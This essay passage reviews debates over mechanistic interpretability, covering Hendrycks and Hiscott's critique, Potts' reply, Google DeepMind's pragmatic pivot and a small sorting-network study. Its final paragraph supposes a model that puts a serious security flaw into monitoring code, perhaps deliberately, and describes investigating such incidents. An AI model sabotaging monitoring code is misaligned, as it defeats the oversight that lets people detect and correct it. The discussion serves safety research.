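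Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They say large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following molecules. An advanced model's weights can fill terabytes, and if someone could summarize them in a paragraph, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so large. A summary short enough for people to use would omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

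Hendrycks and Hiscott also base their argument on the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, hardly changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. An analysis of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, took months and gave only a partial account of one task. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can identify and alter without tracing the underlying mechanism.

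The sorting study partly answers the point about unusual cases, because it explains why single-stage networks fail on runs of consecutive integers in terms of how their attention works. But one would expect a short explanation to exist for a network with two attention layers and a one-line task, so the study doesn't show that explanations of large models can also account for unusual cases. Mahale found that the explanation for one task in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the analyst's choices.

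Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to skeptics that success stories are accumulating quickly and that networks should be easier to understand than biological systems. Researchers can read every weight of a network, rerun it as often as they like and change one part at a time, which no biologist can do with a brain. This makes experiments easier but doesn't guarantee that the resulting explanation will be short enough to use.

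Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, takes a position between these. In 2025 it stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering because it was disappointed with the progress, including its own. The team still regards reverse engineering as one bet among several and doesn't say that others should stop. It asks researchers to judge the work by results on concrete safety tasks and to try the simplest methods first.

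The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains the change. These tools break a network's internal state into a small number of active features that people may be able to interpret. The team had predicted that a classifier built on such features would hold up better on new kinds of input than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The features helped researchers discover things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better once researchers knew what they were looking for.

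In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that ambitious reverse engineering had been basically useless for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests. The method that worked, subtracting the difference between two prompts, is close to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding a clear path to impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. This is a fair defense of studying small networks out of curiosity. The clock and pizza solutions may have prompted later researchers to look for multiple solutions in tasks where the difference matters, and the sorting study cites them as a precedent. But this defense depends on what the research may lead to later, and it doesn't add to the safety value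 the existing catalogs have today.

By 2026, companies were emphasizing applications more than complete accounts of networks. Anthropic said on its interpretability team's page that it increasingly applied its methods to real models, and that plain-language descriptions of the models' internal workings made unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In the essay *Intentional Design*, the interpretability company Goodfire presents interpretability as the key to steering training. The sorting researchers also steered training on a small scale, but they only changed the starting weights, and they needed to look inside the networks mainly to check whether the change had worked.

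The sorting study partly meets Google DeepMind's standard. The team accepts falsifiable predictions as a test of understanding, such as handmade inputs that should make a network fail, and a run of consecutive integers is such an input. But the team also wants researchers to work on safety problems in current models, and sorting small lists involves neither a safety problem nor a current model.

This kind of reasoning may be more promising for investigating incidents. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might have been confused or might have acted deliberately, and the developers would need a rigorous case for either explanation before they could respond properly. In a companion post, Google DeepMind calls this work the science of misalignment. Investigators would have to list the possible explanations, find situations in which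 they predict different behavior, and allow for an explanation that nobody had listed.
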